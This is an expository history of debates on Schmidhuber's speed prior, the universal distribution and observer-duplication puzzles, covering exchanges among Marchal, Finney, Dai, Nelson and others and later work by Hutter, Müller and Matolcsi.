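On 19 December a list member asked what made FAST the natural choice, and proposed an alternative called FASTER. In phase $i$, FASTER runs every program of up to $2^i$ bits for $2^i$ steps. This is impractical on an ordinary computer, since phase 5 already involves billions of programs. But suppose a computer could duplicate itself whenever it read a new input bit, with one copy continuing from 0 and the other from 1. It would run all the programs in parallel and finish phase 5 in 32 units of time. A string of 20 random bits would appear about as soon as a string of 20 ones. On that machine, a speed prior built on FASTER would satisfy Schmidhuber's postulate without making randomness improbable. The list member added that a quantum computer would also change which strings are quick to compute.

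Schmidhuber replied that FASTER does not compute each universe as quickly as that universe's fastest program, and that endless duplication leads to uncountable sets, for which there is no evidence. He also said that quantum physics requires no machine more powerful than his general Turing machines.

His first point holds for ordinary machines, but the objection was about which machine to assume. The appeal to uncountable sets doesn't work, because a self-duplicating computer has made only finitely many copies at any finite time. It also doesn't help that an ordinary computer can eventually calculate whatever a quantum computer can, since $S$ depends on how long the calculation takes. The invariance theorem limits the effect of changing machines on program length to a constant, but no comparable guarantee for running time covers every conceivable machine. Schmidhuber called FAST "machine-independent"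 in his list post, which is true only among machines that can imitate one another without much delay. He could still prefer ordinary machines as the simplest assumption, but the prediction of hidden patterns would then depend on that preference.

### A speed prior that counts length once

The objection about random strings later received a mathematical treatment. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that, up to a constant factor,

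$$S(x)=\sum_{p\text{ prints }x}\frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

The reason is that $p$ first prints $x$ in a phase numbered about $|p|+\log_2 t(p,x)$. That phase has weight $2^{-|p|}/t(p,x)$, and the definition of $S$ multiplies it by a further $2^{-|p|}$ for the program. Filan and colleagues proposed a variant that drops the extra factor:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\text{ prints }x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

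Each random bit now halves the probability, as Dai had wanted, and computing time reduces it slightly further. The table uses the same assumptions as the 20-bit example.

| Prior | One random string of 20 bits | All strings of 20 bits | All strings of 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | $2^{-20}$ | 1 | 1 |
| Speed prior $S$ | $2^{-44}$ | $2^{-24}$ | $2^{-1009}$ |
| Variant $S_{Kt}$ | $2^{-20}/20$ | 1/20 | 1/1,000 |

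The variant also satisfies a version of Schmidhuber's postulate, in which the strings that no program can print within $t$ steps have a total weight of at most $1/t$. The difference is in how one measures time. A copying program running alone prints 20 random bits in 20 steps, but FAST takes tens of millions of steps to print them because it also runs all the other programs. One can therefore favour quickly computed universes without concluding that quantum noise is pseudorandom. That conclusion requires counting the time spent searching through all the programs, not only the time spent running the right one.

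Filan and colleagues also studied how well one can predict a sequence with each prior. If a program generates the sequence deterministically in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of its length), the number of mistakes with either prior grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. For sequences that involve chance, they proved that if the probabilities are quick to estimate, the expected loss from using $S_{Kt}$ for $n$ predictions exceeds that of someone who knows the true probabilities by at most about $\sqrt{n\log n}$. They found no useful bound for $S$ and suspected that none holds.

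The doubled exponent suggests that predictions from $S$ could be overconfident, because it roughly squares the odds. A fair coin's odds would stay even, but a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has odds of 9 to 1, which $S$ would turn into about 81 to 1. Someone using $S$ could still predict heads each time without making extra mistakes, but would lose money by betting at those odds.

Neither prior is quick to compute. The time needed for $S$ grows at most exponentially with the length of the string, and the best bound for $S_{Kt}$ is doubly exponential. Filan and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method can approximate either prior to every fixed accuracy. If one could, a simple program could use it to print, at each step, the bit that the prior made less likely. That sequence would be quick to compute, so the prior should predict it with few mistakes, but every prediction would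 be wrong.

### Predictions about our universe

Schmidhuber drew three physical predictions from $S$. One concerns beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. Standard physics gives only the probability that a neutron will decay in a given time. Under $S$, a short and fast generator determines when each neutron decays, and the decays of widely separated neutrons may follow a common pattern. He suggested that nobody had found such a pattern because nobody had looked for one systematically.

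Finding such a generator would be remarkable evidence for Schmidhuber's theory, but he recognised that failing to find one would count for little, because data can look random even when a short program computes them, as the second billion binary digits of pi do. Incomplete data make the search harder. The sequence 1, 2, 3 up to 100 has an obvious pattern, but someone who sees only 7, 19, 54 and 57 might miss it. Levin's search would eventually find a program that fits the data, but there is no known limit on how long it would take. Schmidhuber also allowed that the universe's program might prevent its inhabitants from discovering the generator.

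The prediction about the universe's duration follows from the halving of the weights. If each period of history takes about the same amount of computing, lasting $2^n$ times the present age requires about $n$ further phases, and the chance of this is at most $2^{-n}$. For a universe about 14 billion years old, the chance of reaching 14 trillion is therefore less than one in a thousand. Schmidhuber noted that this might not hold if early states were much harder to compute than later ones, and he conceded that nobody can verify the prediction. The doubt about the $1/t$ rule also applies here, because the prediction concerns when the computation stops. If the weights fell more slowly, a long future would be much more likely.

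In a later conference paper, *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) added that large-scale quantum computation would not work well. The reasoning is that, as far as anyone knows, the time an ordinary computer needs to simulate a quantum computer grows exponentially with the quantum computer's size. A universe in which large quantum computers work would therefore be slow to compute, and $S$ makes such a universe improbable. Schmidhuber repeated the predictions about quantum computation and the universe's age on Serious Science, a website where researchers explain their work.

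This prediction has become harder to defend. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) describes experiments in the "classical hard regime", where a quantum processor's results are hard to reproduce on ordinary computers. A team at Google has suggested using such experiments to infer the structure of molecules from nuclear magnetic resonance data. These results don't settle the matter, because "won't work well" sets no threshold. A much stronger test would be a quantum computer that did in an afternoon what takes the best known classical method $2^{100}$ steps. A believer in $S$ would then have to suppose that an undiscovered fast classical method exists.

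### Hidden patterns and faster-than-light signals

The measured properties of entangled particles remain correlated however far apart the particles are. Schmidhuber thought that the outcomes of these measurements, too, might come from a pseudorandom generator, and that the pattern might be nonlocal, linking distant places directly. A program can easily create such links, since two points that are far apart in a simulated universe may be next to each other in the computer's memory.

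In September 2002 Standish called the theory with a resource-limited machine "Schmidhuber II". Dai (2002), in *Schmidhuber II implies FTL communications*, replied that he had just found a paper, Yurtsever's *Quantum Mechanics and Algorithmic Randomness* (1999), showing that such a theory would permit faster-than-light signals.

Yurtsever imagined two distant observers, Alice and Bob, who receive a stream of entangled pairs. As long as both measure along an agreed direction, they obtain identical strings of bits (after Alice swaps her 0s and 1s). Bob can't send a message by changing his direction, because the proportion of 1s in Alice's string stays the same. Yurtsever proposed using compressibility instead. If the outcomes normally come from a short program, Bob can send a 0 by leaving his apparatus alone, so that Alice's next block of bits is compressible. He can send a 1 by varying his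 measuring direction at random, which destroys the pattern. If long blocks are compressible often enough, Alice and Bob can use standard error-correcting codes to communicate reliably. Yurtsever concluded that quantum outcomes must almost certainly be incompressible if nothing can signal faster than light.

This argument has two weaknesses as an objection to $S$. Alice needs a good approximation to Omega to tell which blocks are compressible, and no halting program can compute Omega to arbitrary accuracy. Bob needs a truly random sequence to scramble his measurements, and Yurtsever suggests a roulette wheel, but in a universe drawn from $S$ the wheel is probably pseudorandom too. *An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) has a theorem with the same limitation. If the choices of measurement are incompressible and signalling is impossible, then the outcomes must be uncomputable.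 Someone who denies that anything is incompressible can accept the theorem and still hold that the outcomes are computable.

Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016) removed both weaknesses in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable*. In their setup, Alice and Bob each have a box with a binary setting and a binary output. A program determines each output from the two settings and the round number. John Bell had proved that no local mechanism can reproduce certain quantum correlations, so if the boxes reproduce them deterministically, at least one output, say Bob's, must depend on the other box's setting in infinitely many rounds.

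Bob has to learn the program behind his box. In some rounds, he and Alice use settings agreed in advance. Bob goes through all the programs that run within a known time limit and adopts the first one that fits the outputs so far. After finitely many mistakes he has a correct program, though he never knows that he has. In the other rounds, Alice enters a bit of her message, and Bob looks for a setting at which, according to his current program, his output would reveal her bit. They use a prearranged sequence to determine which kind of round comes next. The sequence must be too hard for the boxes' program to predict, but a slower program can compute it, so Alice and Bob need neither Omega nor a source of true randomness. If they are far enough apart, the message arrives before light could.

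The protocol requires Alice and Bob to know some limit on the boxes' running time, because no method can learn every computable function. The result is especially awkward for Schmidhuber because $S$ makes fast generators probable, so a generous guess at the limit would very likely be high enough. A defender of slow pseudorandomness can reply that nobody knows a limit.

Schmidhuber has two possible replies. The first is to reject the theorem's assumption that the boxes' program can't anticipate the sequence of rounds. A program that computes the whole universe also computes Alice and Bob, including every setting they choose, so it could fix the outcomes accordingly. This idea, which physicists call superdeterminism, is consistent, but it makes the agreement between experiments and quantum theory depend on a contrived correlation between the particles and the experimenters' choices. The program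 would have to produce that correlation while staying short and fast.

The more modest reply is that the signal might never arrive in practice. Bendersky and colleagues give no bound on how long Bob takes to learn the program. If the generator took 300 bits to describe, he might have to try about $2^{300}$ candidates, far more than he could test in the present age of the universe. Nonlocal patterns could then exist without anyone being able to exploit them. But Schmidhuber also urged physicists to search for these patterns in data from entangled particles. If they found the generator, and it worked as the theorem assumes, they could use it to send messages faster than light. A pattern in beta decay would not allow this, since it does not depend on a distant experimenter's choice of setting.

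## Observers and the universal distribution, 2001 to 2026

Schmidhuber's rule for working out which universe you are in counts each universe once, whether it contains one copy of you or a thousand. If you already know exactly which universe you are in, the rule doesn't help you work out which of your copies you will turn out to be. Marchal complained in 2001 that Schmidhuber was ignoring this question, and was still making the same complaint ten years later.

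### Twenty rounds of duplication

On 27 January 2001, Marchal argued to Schmidhuber that if a machine destroys you in Brussels and rebuilds you in both Washington and Moscow, you can't know what you will see next, even though an onlooker can know everything that will happen. If you are sure you will find yourself in Washington, the copy in Moscow will know you were wrong, and likewise if you are sure of Moscow. You can't expect to find yourself in both cities, since neither copy will have that experience. If you expect nothing at all, you expect to die, which contradicts the assumption that you survive copying. Marchal called this uncertainty first-person indeterminacy, and in *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)* he derived it from the fact that the process is completely determinate.

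If every copy keeps returning to Brussels and going through the machine, writing W or M in a diary each time, there will be 1,048,576 diaries after 20 rounds, one for each possible sequence. Only 2,047 programs are ten bits long or shorter, so fewer than 0.2% of the diaries can be generated by a program at least ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. Yet a short program, "print every sequence of 20 Ws and Ms", generates the whole collection.

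One of the diaries spells out the first 20 binary digits of pi, with W for 1 and M for 0. Marchal imagined its owner wearing pi on his T-shirt and said the owner would be wrong to think that pi could help him predict the next duplication, a remark Schmidhuber quoted back to him in February 2001. The two theories give different odds for that prediction. If the diary has matched pi for a thousand rounds, a history that departs from pi at round 1,001 needs a program perhaps 30 bits longer than one that continues to match it. A prior based on program length therefore favours the city that matches pi's next digit by about a billion to one. But the machine is certain to produce one copy in each city, so if the two copies count equally, the odds are even regardless of the earlier match with pi.

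Marchal's elimination argument proves only that you can't be certain. Concluding that the odds are equal requires a further premise. Schmidhuber asked him which probability distribution he had in mind. Marchal answered that there were other ways to handle uncertainty, such as Dempster-Shafer theory, in which lacking a belief is different from disbelieving. Schmidhuber replied that these methods work with sets of ordinary distributions and so are not an alternative to them. Marchal didn't favour equal counting in general either. He had said in January that, for a machine that runs every program, giving equal weight to every recurrence of your present state would predict white noise, so the weights have to go to whole histories. He hoped that the white rabbits would cancel one another out, as waves do in quantum mechanics, but admitted he was "at a billion miles" from the right measure.

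In March 2011 a list member posting as Digital Physics restated Schmidhuber's 1999 position that the short program for the whole set has no predictive value and only the program for one's own history has any. Digital Physics also thought that patternless diaries contradicted daily experience. Marchal replied that if you separate particles prepared in an equal mixture of two states, and write W for one path and M for the other, you can bet that the record will be incompressible. Digital Physics accepted this.

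Marchal added that Schmidhuber had "missed the first person indeterminacy" and could keep his position only by denying that a finite string is ever random. The second charge is false, because Schmidhuber had told him in 2001 that a duplicated person's record is at worst random. Digital Physics was right about the short program, although Marchal had mentioned the whole set only to illustrate the diarists' uncertainty. The diarists need weights to predict anything, but Marchal offered only a logic for what they can be certain of.

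Standish parted from Schmidhuber over what complexity measures. He thought that it should count only the bits that matter to the observer, which puts random strings among the simplest. One way to make this precise is to group all the strings that mean the same thing to an observer:

$$C(\text{meaning})=-\log_2(\text{share of all strings that have it})$$

To an observer who notices only whether a diary has a pattern, all patternless diaries mean the same thing. If they make up 99.8% of all diaries, "patternless" has a complexity of about 0.003 bits. A diary of 20 Ws has a probability of about one in a million and a complexity of 20 bits. Unlike in Standish's 1999 scheme, the observer determines which bits are fixed and which are "don't care" bits. A drawback is that two observers may disagree about which worlds are simple. A diarist can also use this measure to predict that his diary will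 look patternless, but not to predict the next city.

### Finney's multiverse

Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, assigned weights to observers by combining the Solomonoff prior, which he called the universal distribution, with the "absolute self-selection assumption". He proposed that only information patterns exist, including numbers, programs, universes, observers and observer-moments (single moments of someone's experience). The measure of each pattern is the fraction of all possible programs that output it. Finney linked measure to experience with a principle he called relatively vague: "You are more likely to be a high measure information object." He conceded that this seems to allow you to be a table or the number 3, and suggested comparing only patterns similar to ourselves.

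A program that listed every detail of a person's mind would be enormous, so Finney expected most of a person's measure to come from the two-part programs that Dai had proposed in the 1990s, in which $u$ runs a universe and $q$ finds the person in it:

$$\text{measure of the observer}\approx 2^{-(|u|+|q|)}$$

This counts against large universes, because they have more places to search. Finney therefore predicted that the universe should not be much bigger than humans need, that aliens should not vastly outnumber us, and that the future should not contain vastly more people than are alive now.

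The first of these looks doubtful. Picking out one galaxy among a hundred billion takes about 37 bits, so the theory requires a program for a universe with a single galaxy to be at least 37 bits longer than a program for a universe with all of them. That is possible, because the program may need extra instructions to stop at one galaxy, but nobody knows how to check.

Five days later, Finney's *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005) listed the difficulties. His old worry about uncomputable weights had grown. If measure determines what we experience, he reasoned, then we experience the effects of an uncomputable formula and so interact with actual infinities. He had spent much of the previous day arguing that such interaction was impossible. He was also no longer content with universal machines agreeing only up to a constant factor, because if one machine makes heads more likely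 and another makes tails more likely, "they can't both be right". He hoped someone would eventually identify a "unit" machine of which all the others are variants, but admitted that this was relatively unlikely.

He then turned to many-worlds quantum mechanics, crediting the objection to Dai. The many-worlds universe splits at every quantum event. After $n$ two-way splits, $q$ has to specify one branch out of $2^n$, which takes $n$ more bits. A universe with a single history and a pseudorandom generator doesn't need these extra bits. If the generator takes 100 bits, the person in the single history has more measure than the person in any given branch after 101 splits. Finney thought it bizarre but not impossible that most branches contain the same people, including Marchal and Standish. If they don't, most of our measure comes from universes in which a short generator determines every quantum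 outcome, and everything since before the Big Bang was settled in advance, down to which sperm reached which egg.

So Finney arrived at the speed prior's pseudorandom physics without penalizing running time. But the comparison is misleading because it weighs the generator's single history against only one branch at a time. All the branches together far outweigh that history, as the noisy histories did in Dai's comparison without a time limit. An observer should therefore expect real noise before he looks at his own record. After looking, he should believe in a short generator only if it reproduces that record, and nobody has found one that does.

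### The aliens' oracle

Finney's remaining problem was the halting oracle, a device that correctly reports, for any program, whether it halts. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, retells the thought experiment Dai used, in which aliens who have otherwise proved honest and benevolent tell us they have such a device. No computable universe can contain one, so the universal distribution gives their claim a probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. Finney agreed that we shouldn't make the distribution the foundation of everything unless we are absolutely certain that oracles can't exist.

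The universal distribution gives zero weight to the claim that the device is right about every program, but a relatively large weight to any finite list of its answers. If one knows how many of the first million programs halt, one can reproduce the device's answers for them by running them all until that many have stopped, then writing "no" for the rest. Specifying the number of programs and the number that halt takes about fifty bits, plus a fixed routine. Someone who trusted the universal distribution would therefore come to predict the device's answers very well, while remaining certain that it was not right about every program.

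Schmidhuber's wider priors meet this objection. The oracle's answers form the halting sequence, which is formally describable in Schmidhuber's sense. His prior for machines that can revise their output upwards gives the complete, infinite sequence a positive probability, so the aliens' claim starts with a probability above zero, which evidence can raise.

Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, argued that no such widening is enough. Berry's paradox concerns "the smallest number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words", a phrase that defines the number in twelve. Take any prior $P$ that you can define, and consider the first string whose probability under $P$ is below some absurdly small number. You have just described that string briefly, so a truly universal prior should have given it more. Abram Demski, whose remark about conceivable uncomputable universes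 had prompted the discussion, asked whether this depended on tying probability to length of description. Dai answered with a version that doesn't:

$$P'(x)=\begin{cases}1/3^n & \text{if }x\text{ is the first string with }P(x)<1/(3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow n)\\ c\,P(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the arrows stand for a very fast-growing operation. The operation gives 3 for $n=1$ and about 7.6 trillion for $n=2$, so $P'$ already exceeds $P$ by a factor of more than 800 billion at $n=2$. No fixed fraction of $P'$ stays below $P$ for every $n$, so $P$ isn't universal. Hutter's 2000 proof about describable priors used the same trick, and Dai extended it to any prior that a language can define. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* pointed out that the argument can fail if $P$ itself is long and complicated,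 because the neglected string may then have no short description either, though few people want a complicated prior as the foundation of everything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory, thought Dai was judging the universal distribution by the wrong standard. It is meant to do as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, and a human who reasons about oracles is presumably still computable. Dai replied with an adversary that always makes the next bit the opposite of the one the distribution favours. The rule "always guess 0" then beats the distribution by an unlimited number of correct guesses. Yudkowsky pointed out that the distribution's probabilities would move towards fifty-fifty on such a sequence. If one scores its probabilities instead of its guesses, it never falls more than a fixed amount behind any computable method.

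He was right about the scoring, and that gives a forecaster a strong guarantee. The guarantee is less useful to Finney, who had used the distribution to determine what exists.

### Caring in place of odds

Dai had by then given up UD+ASSA, which he had been the first to propose. He explained why in two posts on 26 September 2007, and reposted both in 2019 as *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. In his thought experiment, a mad scientist has permanently uploaded you into a computer and will support your family if you win a guessing game. He rolls a ten-sided die, and if it lands on 0, he makes 90 copies of you that run in parallel. He then asks you whether the die landed on 0, and all the copies have to give the same answer. Across the ten possible rolls, 100 of you face the question, and 91 of them are in the world where the die landed on 0. The self-selection assumption therefore gives a probability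 of 0.91 that it did. But answering "no" wins support for your family in nine of the ten worlds. Dai would say "no", and he gives his reasons without mentioning where he is likely to be.

Two comments on the repost weaken this as a refutation. First, you can believe that you are probably in the world with the 0 and still say "no", because the scientist pays once per world, not once per copy. Second, 0.91 may be the wrong figure by the theory's own rules. If the locating program finds "the prisoner" and then has to specify which one, the choice among 91 takes about 6.5 bits, so the copies share the weight of a single prisoner and the probability stays at 0.1. Finney's claim that copies add to measure holds if the program finds each one separately by its position in space. Dai's remaining point is that the probability, whichever figure is right, makes no difference to the decision.

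In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) questioned the distribution itself. He saw no reason to single out one universal machine, and he had learned from a textbook on computability how small a part of mathematics computation is. He had tried a measure based on the length of a set's definition in a formal set theory. This covers far more, but one has to choose the set theory, and it still excludes a device that could decide every statement about sets. Dai concluded that he didn't need an objective measure, because if observers aren't drawn at random, no distribution is needed to draw them from. The weights on universes could instead express how much one cares about what happens in them.

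These weights can replace probabilities for most purposes, but Dai found a preference that is consistent with them and not with standard decision theory. Suppose you would most like to eat an apple in universe A and an orange in universe B. Next best is the reverse, then apples in both, and last oranges in both. If you maximise $P(A)\,U(\cdot)+P(B)\,U(\cdot)$, preferring the first arrangement to apples in both means that you value an orange in B above an apple in B. Preferring the second to oranges in both means the opposite, so no probabilities and utilities fit this ranking. The preference is confused if A and B are rival guesses about a single real world, but reasonable if both exist, because you may want variety across them.

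Dai gave this example in October 2007 to Rolf Nelson, who still thought that UD+ASSA was the best available explanation of a lawful world. Nelson (2007), in *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?*, described three kinds of place where you might be living. In the first, the known laws of physics hold until 1 November 2007 and then change completely. In the second, they continue to hold. In the third, you are in a chance fluctuation in an endless uniform gas, which has looked like our world so far and will soon dissolve. Nelson asked what the odds were that you are in the second. Dai told him to forget the odds. He considered himself to be living in all three, but he hardly cared about the first and third, because their high algorithmic complexity showed that they were too arbitrary or random.

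Nelson objected that the gas isn't complex, because its laws are about as simple as laws can be. Only the description of where you are in it is long. Dai then said that he could ignore the gas because nothing he did there would have consequences, and Nelson pointed out that his actions would have consequences until 1 November. Nelson had the stronger argument, because caring about simple universes isn't enough to justify ignoring the fluctuation. Dai's weights also need a penalty for the length of the description of the observer's location, as in UD+ASSA.

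Nelson also asked how Dai had got from a problem about decisions to the view that there was nothing left to explain. Dai divided the question in two. He said he should expect the future to be lawful because he cared mostly about the worlds where it is, and acted accordingly. As for why he was in a lawful world now, he tentatively answered that somebody has to be, and it might as well be us. This second answer is weak, since an inhabitant of any world could give it. The first also avoids the issue. If rabbits start flying tomorrow, a believer in the universal distribution will have been badly wrong, but Dai will only have been living in a world he cared little about.

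Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, apparently reinvented UD+ASSA in 2011, according to a wiki entry called *UDASSA*. Dai told Christiano that he had already dropped it for updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best overall policy without first working out which copy it is.

### Locating the observer since 2010

Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, judges a theory together with a program that locates the observer, and prefers the pair with the shortest total length. His starting example is the string 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, the whole numbers in binary. It contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe, and by the usual standard it is a perfect theory of everything. But to use it you have to know where in the string you are, and stating the position takes as many bits as the record itself. A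 Sun-centred system needs three more bits than an Earth-centred one, to specify which of the eight planets is ours, but saves far more by simplifying the orbits. Schmidhuber's collection of all computable universes gains almost nothing, because finding our place in it is as hard as finding an ordinary theory of our universe. Hutter's rule supports Digital Physics's position on the man in the pi T-shirt, since "follow pi" is a much shorter way to locate him than a list of a thousand cities.

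The physicist Markus Müller starts with the observer and tries to derive the external world. In *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), he imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan and simulate him, and who asks whether he will really wake up in the simulation. No outside test can settle this, because the simulated person will say yes in either case. This is Marchal's point that knowing everything an onlooker knows may not determine what you will experience. The published version, *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), proposes to assume that universal induction, the kind of prediction Solomonoff devised, works in these cases as it does in ordinary science. Müller argues that observers who follow this rule will typically find themselves in what looks like an external world with simple probabilistic laws. He also concludes that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, a brain formed by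 atoms coming together by chance, however many such brains exist. Müller therefore accepts Marchal's question but rejects the counting of copies. He concedes that nobody else can check the more exotic predictions, and hopes that success in the ordinary cases will support them.

Matolcsi's view is closer to Dai's. Besides raising the aliens' oracle and the choice of machine, he objects that the distribution gives more weight to simple descriptions of a person's location as well as to simple laws. In 2007 Nelson had relayed Yudkowsky's example of building a unique arrow pointing at yourself so that a search program can find you more easily. In Matolcsi's version, civilisations compete to build the largest golden obelisk. He doubts that Schmidhuber's speed prior would help, because it penalises only the logarithm of the running time, so being twice as early in a universe's history gains you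 only one bit.

Matolcsi thinks the pseudorandomness problem that troubled Finney can be solved. If the short programs describe probability distributions rather than single histories, "a random branch" becomes a simple hypothesis. He still uses probabilities for rain or inflation, but when a question involves copies or simulations, he declines to give any and asks what decision is at stake. Schmied (2026), in *PSA*, finds weights based on caring "a bit unmotivated". Schmied suggests doing without a measure and instead adding up every occurrence of an experience, using a number system where infinity plus one is larger than infinity. The total then depends on the order in which one adds the worlds, and Schmied suspects that the only principled order may be one supplied by a universal Turing machine.
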